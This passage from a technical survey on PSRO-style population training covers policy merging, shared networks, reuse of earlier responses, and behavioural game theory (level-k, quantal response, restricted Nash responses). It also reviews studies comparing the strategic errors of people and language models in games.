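$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j \theta_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{e^{p_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} e^{p_l}},$$

where θ_j contains the network weights of policy *j* and *p_j* is its equilibrium probability. The formula keeps the shares fairly even. Two policies with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1 get shares of about 62% and 38%. The network then trains as usual, so the merging needs no extra games.

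Lian compared five ways to initialise a response in Liar's Dice: three standard methods for drawing random weights, inheritance and merging. Inherited and merged networks received higher rewards at the start of training than those with random weights. Lian reports that the merged network converged in about half as many training games as the others and ended with the highest average reward.

The merged start also led to lower exploitability in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, with 20,000 and 200,000 training games per response. This is better evidence than rewards alone, because rewards from different runs depend on different opponents. Lian's theoretical argument is weaker because it concerns how well the network plays before training, while the quality of the response depends on the policy at the end of training.

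Merging also has a technical limit, because averaging weights approximates the average of the policies' behaviour only if the networks are already similar. Two networks with very different weights can play identically, but their average may play badly. Lian acknowledges this requirement, adds that the results are sensitive to the number of merged policies, and leaves larger games for future work.

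### One network for the whole population

NeuPL shares skills among policies by storing them all in one network. The network takes a mixture of opponents as an additional input and produces a response to that mixture. If one policy learns to move or aim better, the others can improve with it. All the distinct policies keep training, so a response that was weak when the next one started can still improve.

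Liu and colleagues designed NeuPL for symmetric zero-sum games and found that it could exploit strong opponents in ways that comparable methods missed. New strategies became easier to find as the population grew, whereas they become harder to find when every network starts from scratch.

But when policies share weights, training one can change another. The 2024 work illustrates this with a game in which one player announces left, middle or right, and the other earns a point for choosing a different direction. Suppose the first player always announces "left". The second player learns how to respond to "left" but gets no practice with "middle" or "right", so its responses to them can drift whenever the shared network changes. When a new policy for the first player later announces "middle", it faces an opponent that keeps changing, and training may never converge.

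In their newer method, Liu and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the shared network during each round and train the new response against policies from that copy. The shared network learns to imitate the new response and the old policies at the same time. If the imitation were exact in both cases, the method would have the same convergence guarantee as Joint PSRO.

The method stored up to 64 policies per player in a single network and converged about as fast as exact Joint PSRO in six small games. The evidence for convergence is much stronger in those games than in capture-the-flag because an exact solver could check every result.

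### Reusing earlier responses

Smith and colleagues reuse knowledge about particular opponents. An equilibrium mixture often includes policies from earlier rounds, and training against them again repeats work. Their method for two-player games, Mixed-Oracles, trains a response only to the opponent's newest policy. It stores an estimate *Q*(*o*, *a* | π) of how much each action *a* will earn after observation *o* against each opponent policy π. To respond to a mixture σ, it averages the stored estimates:

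$$Q(o, a \mid \sigma) = \sum_{\pi} \sigma(\pi)\, Q(o, a \mid \pi).$$

The new policy picks the action with the highest average.

In a small version of Gathering, where players compete for apples that regrow faster when other apples are nearby, Mixed-Oracles converged in roughly half as many rounds as PSRO, used a quarter of the training simulation, and ended with about 30% lower regret. In Leduc poker, Mixed-Oracles found a solution of similar quality with far fewer training steps. Smith and colleagues first tuned the training settings separately for single opponents and for mixtures, but in Gathering the advantage remained when all methods used the same settings.

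The regret counts only gains from switching to policies found during the run or to a small set of test policies, so the true exploitability may be higher. Mixed-Oracles also both reuses earlier training and makes learning easier by replacing a varying opponent with a single one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each change.

Averaging also introduces an error, because the weights ignore what the opponent's moves reveal. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, the learner holds the queen and faces a bet, and the opponent was equally likely to draw a policy that always bets or one that bets only with the king. Calling earns 0 on average against the first policy and −2 against the second, so the formula gives it a value of −1, the same as folding. But a bet is twice as likely to come from the policy that always bets. With the correct weights of ⅔ and ⅓, calling earns −⅔,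 which is better than folding. The formula therefore rates calling and folding equally, although a true best response would call.

The rules of the game don't change between rounds either. Bighashdel and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Smith and Wellman that, while PSRO runs, learns a model of how the game responds to actions and uses it in place of some simulated games. Bighashdel and colleagues' joint-experience method needs fewer simulated games because it shares data between players in the same round, so it could be combined with any of these ways of sharing between rounds.

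### Starting from trained policies

A designer can also replace the random starting policy. NeuPL allows any fixed policy in its place, including one trained beforehand. DeepMind started AlphaStar's population with networks trained to imitate human StarCraft players.

Stronger starting policies could reduce the number of rounds needed. In the bigger-number game, players who start at 6 out of a possible 7 need one round instead of seven. In poker, a competent first opponent would punish constant betting, so the first response would have to bet more selectively.

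Starting with a trained policy doesn't endanger convergence, because double oracle converges from any initial population if the game is finite and responses are exact. A designer can also start with both a trained policy and a random one, which adds only one row to the payoff table. The random policy might help train policies to play against careless opponents, whose mistakes lead to positions that skilled players never reach.

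Using the trained policy's weights to initialise later responses is riskier. If the weights come from human games, the responses may rarely try moves that humans avoid, for the same reason that an inherited poker policy rarely bluffs. One safeguard would be to train two responses in each round, one from the inherited weights and one from random weights, and keep the one with the higher payoff. That doubles the training compute, so it might make sense only every few rounds, or when the inherited response finds no improvement and the loop is about to stop.

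A language model is another kind of trained starting point. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, the model that wrote the policies already had general knowledge of the games, so it did not need to learn the basics each round.

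## How people and AI agents depart from best responses

Even a perfect training run leaves open whether the finished agent's opponents will play best responses, and real players often don't.

In *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) object to equilibrium training in general, without singling out PSRO. Algorithms for poker and similar games usually approximate a Nash equilibrium, which "assumes that all players are perfectly rational", and the resulting strategies exploit weaker opponents inefficiently. Milec and colleagues expect an agent that allows for an opponent's imperfections to win by a much larger margin.

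In the Russell Sage Foundation interview *Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Limitations of Game Theory*, the economist Thomas Palfrey describes Nash equilibrium as a model of "perfectly rational players making perfectly rational decisions all the time", and says real outcomes can be very different because people make mistakes.

Palfrey discusses prediction, while Milec and colleagues discuss what an agent should play. Evidence that people depart from best responses counts directly against equilibrium as a prediction. Whether it also makes equilibrium a bad choice for an agent depends on how much the errors lower that agent's payoff, which differs between zero-sum games and games where interests overlap.

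### Guessing two thirds of the average

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed about 67, and guessing higher makes no sense. If everybody sees this, nobody guesses above 67, and the target cannot exceed about 44. Repeating the argument leads to 0, the only equilibrium.

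*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people's first-round guesses clustered near 37, not at the equilibrium of 0. If the average is 37, the target is two-thirds of that, or 24.7. A typical player who guesses 37 misses the target by about 12 and so isn't best-responding, but a player in this group who guesses 0 does even worse, missing by about 25.

### Counting steps of reasoning

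Level-k models explain such guesses by assuming that people reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0 and guesses 33, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1 and guesses 22, and so on towards 0.

Players' messages to their teammates, classified in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), support this account. One level-1 player wrote, "They will all go for a number of about 50–55", and proposed 35. A level-2 player expected others to respond to a guess of 60 by playing 40, so proposed two thirds of 40.

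A cognitive hierarchy changes one assumption. Each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, not just the level immediately below. *The Architecture of Illusion* (2026) considers, among other cases, a Poisson distribution of levels, in which the share of players who reason *k* steps is

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\,\tau^k}{k!},$$

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-2 player knows the relative numbers of level-0 and level-1 players but believes that nobody reasons further. With τ = 1.1, the two models give these guesses:

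| Steps | Share of players | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 37% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 22.2 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 7% | 14.8 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 2% | 9.9 | 24.8 |

The average guess in this cognitive hierarchy is 36.9, so little more than one step of reasoning per player is enough to reproduce the human result. A player who reasons many steps guesses near 0 in the level-k model but near 24.6 in the cognitive hierarchy, where that is the best response to the players actually present.

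In both models, everyone above level 0 best-responds perfectly to a mistaken belief. Quantal response puts the error in the choice of action instead.

### Quantal response

The most common quantal response model is the logit form, in which the probability of action *a* depends on its expected payoff *u*(*a*):

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}}.$$

The parameter λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows, the choice approaches a best response. If two actions have payoffs of 1 and 0, the player picks the better one 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 3. Players also make large mistakes less often than small ones. At λ = 1, a player choosing between two actions picks the worse one 27% of the time if its payoff is 1 point lower, but only 5% of the time if it is 3 points lower.

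Only the product of λ and the payoff matters, so an estimate of λ from a game scored in cents doesn't apply to one scored in dollars. The estimate also depends on what the researcher assumes about players' beliefs. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits λ to language models using a simplified rule for how they value each action, so it doesn't compare the results with human estimates.

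In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this noisy way to the others' actual, noisy behaviour. For example, suppose two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 4 points if both choose heads, 1 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. The second player wins 1 point if the choices differ.

In the Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses heads half the time, because only an even split leaves the second player indifferent. The prize of 4 points does not affect this probability. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1, the first player chooses heads 72% of the time. The second player chooses heads 39% of the time, compared with 20% in the Nash equilibrium. The model thus predicts that players will choose an action too often when it offers a large payoff, even when opponents can exploit this.

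### Evidence from competitive games

Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura tested equilibrium predictions in 2008 with twelve games in which each player has two actions. Six of the games are constant-sum, so they are strategically the same as zero-sum games. Each of the 108 groups had four people in each role, who were randomly matched with people in the other role for 200 rounds.

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, compare the results with several models. They measure misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted frequencies match the observed ones exactly. It averages 0.085 for Nash equilibrium and 0.009 for logit quantal response equilibrium. In the six constant-sum games alone, the averages are 0.072 and 0.005.

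This comparison favours quantal response somewhat, because the researchers choose λ separately for each game to fit the data, while Nash equilibrium has no parameter to adjust. The logit model usually comes close to a Nash equilibrium when λ is very large, so it could hardly have done much worse than Nash equilibrium. Departures from equilibrium also vary greatly between games, with Nash equilibrium's misfit ranging from 0.003, in a game where people played almost as the theory predicts, to 0.429.

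Zhao and colleagues' own model allows the players' choices to be correlated and reduces the average misfit to 0.004. It has four adjustable parameters in a game with only four possible outcomes, so the better fit is weak evidence that the model describes how people choose.

Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, directly tested how much large payoffs attract players. They designed a repeated game in which both roles earn the same in equilibrium. The action with a role's highest possible payoff is the one to use most in equilibrium for one role and least for the other.

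Among 32 pairs of people, players in the second role chose the tempting action significantly more often than they would in equilibrium, and only 15% of them earned more than their opponent. They improved a little with practice, choosing the tempting action 48% of the time in the first block of rounds and 45% in the second.

Simple reward learning, in which players repeat moves that were rewarded, best explained fewer than 10% of these participants. Most were best explained by a model in which a player also estimates how their own moves influence the opponent. In the disadvantaged role, players who fitted this model better also stayed closer to the equilibrium. People can therefore reason about an opponent and still fall well short of a best response.

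### Whether language models make human errors

AI agents increasingly meet other AI agents, so it also matters how language models depart from best responses. This depends heavily on the model and when it was released, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the experiments below.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared how people and LLMs play rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs. A win scored 3 points and a loss −1, so the game was not strictly zero-sum, but its equilibrium is the same. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move, so a player who spots the rule can win most rounds.

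People beat the simplest of these fixed programs much more often than chance but did no better than random play against the three most complex. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people overall. They did clearly better than people against two of the three most complex programs, but neither people nor models beat the most complex one. These three models also found the patterns sooner, though people eventually reached similar win rates. The smaller open model GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on.

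Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write short programs that predict each player's next move, so that they could compare the errors. The program for people tracks how often the opponent plays each move. The programs for the two Gemini models track how those frequencies depend on the previous move, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses an even larger table. The program for people predicted the models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true.

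People and the AI models shared some weaknesses. The programs that predict their moves all treat the opponent as someone who isn't modelling the player in return (level-1 reasoning). This is consistent with both people and models winning less often against opponent programs that adapted to them. The predictive programs for people, the Gemini models and GPT OSS 120B also include a tendency to repeat the last move. But a program that predicts moves well may not describe how a player chose them, and the program for people describes average behaviour, which hides differences between individuals.

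*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reported that an earlier generation of models resembled people more closely. Like people, those models switched strategy in response to the last result, but they applied such rules more rigidly.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong choices

A player can fail to play a best response by misjudging the opponent, or by judging the opponent correctly but choosing a worse action. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, separated the two errors. A language model repeatedly played a two-action game against an opponent who drew actions from a fixed, hidden distribution. The researchers asked the model for its estimate of that distribution and also decoded an estimate from the network's internal activity. They then calculated what a best response to each estimate would have earned.

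In three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, the main problem was how the models chose their actions. A best response to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This percentage doesn't measure the size of the loss, because it includes games where the model put only slightly too much probability on the worse action. But the loss was large. Llama's play achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, and a best response to its decoded estimate would have achieved nearly all of the remaining improvement.

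Part of the error came from how the options were labeled. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled "A", but a much lower probability when it was labeled "B". Stating the estimate in the prompt reduced this bias and changed the model's choices considerably, but it did not reliably raise payoffs. A quantal response model would describe this bias badly, because errors in that model depend on payoffs rather than labels.

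Newer models did much better. In only 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games, GPT-5.4 mini, answering without written reasoning, would have earned more by best-responding to its own stated belief. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, mostly lacked the bias towards particular labels, and their stated beliefs were usually more accurate. Sobotka and colleagues made the payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini, so their results don't show how often the two reasoning models best-responded.

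Zhao and colleagues had six OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a mini version of each) play Selten and Chmura's games. Quantal response equilibrium fitted the models' play far worse than people's, with an average misfit of 0.243 compared with 0.009. However, people played 200 rounds with feedback, whereas each model made isolated choices and had to answer with a single action label. In a separate three-action game with an equilibrium that needs no randomising, pairs drawn from GPT-5 and its mini version played that equilibrium 98–99% of the time.

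Language models also tend to reason further than people in the guessing game. Teo cites a 2025 study in which frontier models guessed around 18, between level 2 and level 3. Against people who average 37, that guess would miss the target by about 7. The models overestimated their opponents but would still have come closer to the target than the typical person.

### Learning over repeated play

Players who meet many times could learn to best-respond. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which language-model agents do so. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about its opponent, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, samples one hypothesis according to those probabilities and best-responds to it. Early choices may be poor because the agent may sample a wrong hypothesis. As evidence accumulates, the agent's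 choices approach best responses in the situations that actually arise during play, and play eventually comes close to an equilibrium.

Sobotka and colleagues' results cast doubt on the assumption about updating. They measured the correlation between changes in a model's beliefs and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. For the open models' internal estimates, this correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got worse, but more slowly. The theorem also concerns endless repetition, so even an agent that meets its conditions may play badly for a long time.

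Teo found little sign of learning when Qwen 2.5 models, an older open family with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, played a different kind of game. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round and can put any number into a shared pot, which returns 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. A player loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, so a player who cares only about tokens should give nothing. In the human experiments, people start by giving about half and gradually give less over ten rounds. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size.

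Raising the randomness of the models' output made their choices more varied but did not reproduce the human pattern of change. The human result also shows a limit of all such experiments, which measure payoffs in money or points. Someone who gives tokens because they value fairness may be best-responding to their own payoffs, but the researcher would record a mistake.

### What the PSRO authors set out to do

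When Lanctot and colleagues introduced PSRO, they observed that approximate responses are more biologically plausible than exact ones because real players have limited rationality. They also noted that their setup closely resembles level-k models and cognitive hierarchies, and named their parallel training scheme, Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, after the latter.

PSRO was meant to find general policies, whereas behavioural game theory deliberately restricts players' responses to predict human choices better. The human evidence therefore doesn't refute any claim about people in the PSRO paper. The paper's remark about bounded rationality also doesn't imply that PSRO's opponents behave like people, because there is no particular reason to expect an undertrained network to make human mistakes.

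The evidence is relevant to whether the policies are general. Lanctot and colleagues warned that responses to an equilibrium mixture may not generalise to situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches, so their meta-solvers keep some weight on every policy.

This can matter in the guessing game. Suppose there are many players, payoffs fall with distance from the target, and PSRO starts from random guesses averaging 50. With exact responses and an equilibrium meta-solver, PSRO adds 33, then 22, then 15, and continues towards 0. The population soon contains 22, which is close to the winning number against real people, but the equilibrium mixture moves all its weight to the newest and lowest guess.

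## Opponents who make mistakes in zero-sum games

The guessing game has many players, and other people's errors can make the equilibrium guess lose. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player gains whatever the opponent loses by a mistake, so the opponent's errors can't reduce an equilibrium player's expected payoff below the value of the game.

### What equilibrium play guarantees

Let σ* be a player's equilibrium strategy and *v* the value of the game to that player. For every strategy π that the opponent might use,

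$$u(\sigma^*, \pi) \ge v.$$

In equilibrium, the opponent already best-responds to σ* and earns −*v*. No other strategy can earn the opponent more, so a player using σ* never averages less than *v*. The best response is needed only to identify the worst case. The bound holds against any actual opponent, whether an expert, a beginner or a random-number generator.

This guarantee weakens the further a trained mixture is from equilibrium. If a best-responding opponent could take ε more than the value, the mixture is guaranteed only *v* − ε. In the weighted rock-paper-scissors game, PSRO's mixture is all paper after one addition, so it loses 1 point per game to an opponent who always plays scissors. Always playing scissors is a serious mistake, since rock would win 2 points per game against it, but it happens to beat the half-trained agent. In a large game, ε is also uncertain, because trained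 attackers give only a lower bound on ε.

Even an exact equilibrium strategy may respond poorly to a blunder. Suppose the opponent makes a blunder that loses 10 chips and leads to a position that equilibrium play never reaches. The strategy can give back all 10 chips from there and still be an equilibrium strategy, because the opponent has gained nothing by blundering. A trained policy with no practice in such positions might give back more, which would make it exploitable. Stricter definitions of equilibrium require sensible play in these positions too, and Bighashdel and colleagues list finding such equilibria with PSRO as an open problem.

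### The profit left unclaimed

Suppose an opponent in the weighted game plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. Against this opponent, rock earns −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 on average, paper earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and scissors earns −1.2 + 0.2 = −1. The equilibrium mixture of ¼ rock, ½ paper and ¼ scissors earns 0.05 + 0.2 − 0.25 = 0, so it doesn't profit from the opponent's overuse of rock.

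Always playing paper would earn 0.4 points per game against the rock-heavy mixture, but it would lose 1 point per game if the opponent switched to scissors. An opponent could plan this switch, losing about 40 points over 100 games of the mixture, winning them back in 40 games of scissors, and then gaining 1 point per game until the player noticed.

Equilibrium play gains nothing here because it makes all three moves equally good for the opponent. Most games also contain moves that are simply bad. If the opponent had a fourth move that always forfeited a point, and used it 10% of the time, the equilibrium mixture would win an average of 0.1 points per game without adapting to the opponent. How much more a player could win by exploiting mistakes than by playing the equilibrium therefore depends on the game and the kind of mistake.

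### Restricted Nash response

A player could compromise by choosing at random before each game between the equilibrium mixture and constant paper. Playing constant paper a quarter of the time earns an average of 0.1 per game against the rock-heavy opponent, but risks losing up to 0.25 per game on average against other opponents. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) found a better way to balance the gain against the risk.

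A restricted Nash response is a player's equilibrium strategy in a modified game. In this game, the opponent must follow a fixed model of its play with probability *p*, and otherwise it may play any strategy. The player never learns which case applies. At *p* = 0, the restricted Nash response is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model.

In the weighted game, with the rock-heavy mixture as the model, the solution is the ordinary equilibrium for any *p* below 5/12 and constant paper for any *p* above 15/16. In between, it is ¼ rock and ¾ paper:

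| Strategy | Earns against the rock-heavy opponent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium mixture | 0 | 0 |
| ¼ rock, ¾ paper | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Always paper | 0.40 | −1 |

The middle strategy earns seven eighths of the available profit with a quarter of the risk, which is three and a half times what the coin flip earns with the same worst case. It does this by never playing scissors, the move that does worst against the model, while still playing rock often enough to punish an opponent who switches to scissors.

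Johanson and colleagues prove that no equally safe strategy earns more against the model. If a restricted Nash response σ can lose at most ε relative to the value, its payoff in the modified game is

$$p\,u(\sigma, \text{model}) + (1-p)(v - \varepsilon).$$

σ has the highest possible total, so no strategy that is at least as safe can earn more against the model. If one did, it would also do at least as well in the second term, and its total would be higher than σ's.

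The modified game is an ordinary zero-sum game with one extra chance event at the start, so any equilibrium solver can handle it. PSRO could also handle it by having the learner play against the model in a share *p* of its training games and against the usual mixture in the rest.

### Counter-strategies in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the idea in two-player limit Texas hold'em. They typically watched 5 million hands of a program's play, built a model of it in a simplified version of the game, and computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to that model. They chose *p* so that the restricted response would lose at most about 0.1 small bets per hand in the simplified game. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 0.75 small bets per hand.

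The table shows how much each counter-strategy won in the full game against the program it was built to counter, and how much it won on average against seven others. The last column shows how much a near-equilibrium program won against the same target.

| Target | Best response: target | Best response: others | Restricted: target | Restricted: others | Near-equilibrium: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
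| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 | 123 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 |

A60 can lose almost three times as much as a player who folds every hand, yet it beat every best response designed for a different program, by between 48 and 557. The near-equilibrium program beat all seven programs studied, but won only 93 of a possible 2,170 against A60.

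The restricted responses still won less than the near-equilibrium program against programs they were not built for. The near-equilibrium program averaged between 46 and 59 against the same sets of programs. Whether a restricted response is worth using therefore depends on how often its target turns up. The restricted response to A60 wins more than near-equilibrium play if A60 makes up more than about 8% of opponents and the rest resemble these seven programs.

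A player can also keep several counter-strategies and learn during a match which one works best. Johanson and colleagues built one set of four restricted responses and another of four best responses, and used a standard learning rule to choose within each set over 1,000 hands. Against two competition programs that were not used in training, the restricted set won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while the best responses did poorly.

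### When the model is wrong

Even small errors in the model reduce a best response's winnings. S1239 and S1399 are nearly the same program, produced by running one algorithm for different lengths of time. The best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the best response to S1239. The restricted responses' winnings dropped only from 111 to 105.

Restricted responses fail in a different way when the model rests on too little evidence. The safety theorem limits the worst-case loss, but it guarantees extra profit only against the model, and the real opponent may differ from the model. Johanson and Bowling (2009) showed this in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* with an overly aggressive poker program. No strategy in their simplified game could beat the program by more than 28 thousandths of a bet per game. As they raised *p*, the counter-strategies won more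 from the model, but their winnings against the program itself eventually fell. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the counter-strategy less profitable and easier to exploit.

The source of the observations also mattered. A million games of the program playing against itself were useless for building restricted responses, because they left out every situation that the program avoids. With no data on those situations, the model simply predicted that the program would always call. Data from games against an opponent that never folds worked much better, because that opponent forced the program into many more situations.

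Johanson and Bowling therefore replaced the single *p* with a separate confidence for each situation. One version uses

$$p(I) = p_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{s + n_I},$$

where *n_I* is the number of times they had seen the opponent act in situation *I* and *s* is a constant, set to 1 in the experiment. After four observations, the opponent in the modified game must follow the model with probability 0.8*p*_max. After none, it is completely free, so the player prepares for the worst.

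A similar rule, which raises confidence linearly over the first ten observations, also produced useful counter-strategies from self-play data. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, it gained very little, but it also added very little risk unless *p*_max was 1. These tests used a single opponent with only small weaknesses, so they are better evidence that the method avoids damage than of how much it can win.

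### Opponents whose mistakes follow their payoffs

A fixed model treats the opponent's habits as independent of what the player does. A quantal responder's mistakes depend on the payoffs, so they change when the player changes strategy. Milec and colleagues compare two ways to play against such an opponent. If *Q*(σ) is the opponent's noisy reply to strategy σ, they are

$$\sigma_{\text{N}} \in \text{BR}\big(Q(\sigma_{\text{N}})\big), \qquad \sigma_{\text{S}} \in \arg\max_{\sigma}\, u\big(\sigma, Q(\sigma)\big).$$

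The strategy σ_N, from a quantal Nash equilibrium, is a best response to the opponent's noisy reply. The strategy σ_S, from a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, earns the most when the player accounts for how that reply changes with the player's own strategy. This definition assumes that the opponent has learned the player's strategy, for example by watching many games.

The weighted rock-paper-scissors game illustrates the difference when the opponent follows the logit model at λ = 1. Against the equilibrium mixture, all three moves earn the opponent 0, so it plays each a third of the time. Rock would earn the player ⅓ against that uniform play, but as the player shifts from scissors towards rock, the opponent plays more paper. At the quantal Nash equilibrium, the player chooses rock 42% of the time, paper 50% and scissors 8%. The opponent then plays paper exactly half the time, and the player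 earns 0, the same as with the ordinary equilibrium mixture, while risking a loss of 0.35 to a perfect opponent. The best strategy against the logit opponent shifts less towards rock, with about 34% rock, 50% paper and 16% scissors. It earns 0.03 and risks a loss of 0.18.

Milec and colleagues prove that for any λ, there is a zero-sum game in which the quantal Nash strategy earns less against the noisy opponent than the ordinary equilibrium strategy does. The quantal Stackelberg strategy never earns less, because it is the best of a set of options that includes the ordinary equilibrium. It may use a move that is always worse than another if this makes the opponent's good and bad replies look more alike and so causes more errors.

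Computing the quantal Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard in games with several steps and hidden information, even zero-sum ones, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Computing a quantal Nash equilibrium is at least as hard as finding an ordinary equilibrium of a general two-player game, a problem with no known efficient method. The proof of this second result relies on general-sum games, so it doesn't show that the zero-sum case is hard.

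For large games, Milec and colleagues adapt the restricted Nash response. Their opponent responds quantally with probability *p* and best-responds otherwise, and the algorithm adjusts *p* during a first run to raise the player's winnings. They tested it in seven-card Goofspiel, which has almost 100 million possible sequences of play. Gain is what the strategy earns above the value of the game against a simulated quantal opponent:

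| Strategy | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | 1.191 | 0.115 |
| Quantal Nash | 2.357 | 4.045 |
| Restricted quantal response | 2.412 | 3.849 |

The restricted quantal response gained twice as much as near-equilibrium play, but a perfect opponent could take about 33 times as much from it. Compared with near-equilibrium play, it gains 1.22 points more in a good case and loses 3.73 more in the worst case. It is therefore the better choice only if at least three quarters of a player's opponents are quantal and the rest are perfect. Perfect opponents are rare in practice, so the real threshold is probably lower.

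Near-equilibrium play, which used no model of the opponent, gained about half as much as the specialised strategy. In Goofspiel, unlike in weighted rock-paper-scissors, many mistakes evidently lower a player's payoff even when the opponent isn't trying to exploit them.

The simulated opponents made exactly the kind of errors that the algorithms assume. Milec and colleagues also varied λ from 0 to 100 and still found higher gains than with equilibrium play, but their only check on what happens when the model is wrong was to measure the worst case. Gains against a person with a habit unrelated to payoffs, such as repeating the last move, could be smaller than in the simulation.

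### Quantal response inside the training loop

PSRO can also use quantal response as a meta-solver. The logit formula then applies to the policies in the population instead of individual actions, so every policy keeps some probability and the stronger ones get more. Bighashdel and colleagues class this as regularisation, which means smoothing the mixture that new policies train against so that they don't specialise against one exact mixture.

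When the population in the weighted game holds only rock and paper, paper always earns 1 point more than rock, so the quantal mixture at λ = 1 is 27% rock and 73% paper. Its NashConv is 0.54, compared with 2 for the restricted equilibrium of all paper. But the best response to this mixture is paper, which earns 0.27, while scissors earns only 0.19. If the loop discards duplicates, it never finds scissors. At λ = 2 the mixture is 88% paper, scissors becomes the best response, and training continues. Too much noise can therefore stop the search, even though it makes the current mixture less exploitable.

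In *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023), Wang and Wellman tested a quantal meta-solver in Leduc poker. They compared it with their own method, which starts from equal weights, runs replicator dynamics and stops once the players could gain less than a chosen amount by switching strategies within the restricted game. The quantal version did reasonably well, but its learning curve diverged slightly towards the end. They regard the result, which comes from one game, as a sign of potential.

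The evidence for regularisation in general is stronger. In Leduc poker, Wang and Wellman's method beat uniform weights, the restricted equilibrium and projected replicator dynamics. It beat the restricted equilibrium at every stopping threshold they plotted, although performance fell again when the threshold was too high. Its training mixtures were also less exploitable in the full game than the restricted equilibrium. Lower exploitability can't fully explain the method's advantage, because training against the least exploitable mixture gave mixed results and was slower in some games.

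*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 meta-solvers, including a related solver called ADIDAS, on 12 small games. ADIDAS starts from uniform play and follows the quantal response equilibrium as λ grows, aiming for the Nash equilibrium at the end of the path. The noise in the quantal responses helps it choose one equilibrium and largely disappears from the final mixture. Li and colleagues recommend ADIDAS, regret matching and projected replicator dynamics as good defaults for competitive games. Because each solver supplied both the training mixture and the mixture under evaluation, the comparison doesn't show how much of a solver's performance came from better training.

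This training does not make the agent an expert at exploiting human errors. The meta-solver's "mistakes" are choices between whole policies before the game starts, whereas a poker player may misjudge one hand in the middle of a game. If every policy in the population plays that hand well, no mixture of them will make the same error. The researchers also choose λ to improve training, not to match anyone's behaviour.

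Quantal response can model real players in the same framework. Wellman and colleagues note that it applies to payoff tables estimated from simulation as it does to any other game, so a researcher could use it to predict which policies imperfect players would choose. The researcher would need to fit λ to such players and include policies that resemble theirs. Wang and Wellman measured only how close their Leduc mixtures came to equilibrium, and Li, Lanctot and colleagues did not use a quantal meta-solver to train any of the agents they tested against people. Neither experiment therefore shows whether a quantal meta-solver helps an agent win more from opponents who make mistakes.

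## Players who make mistakes when interests overlap

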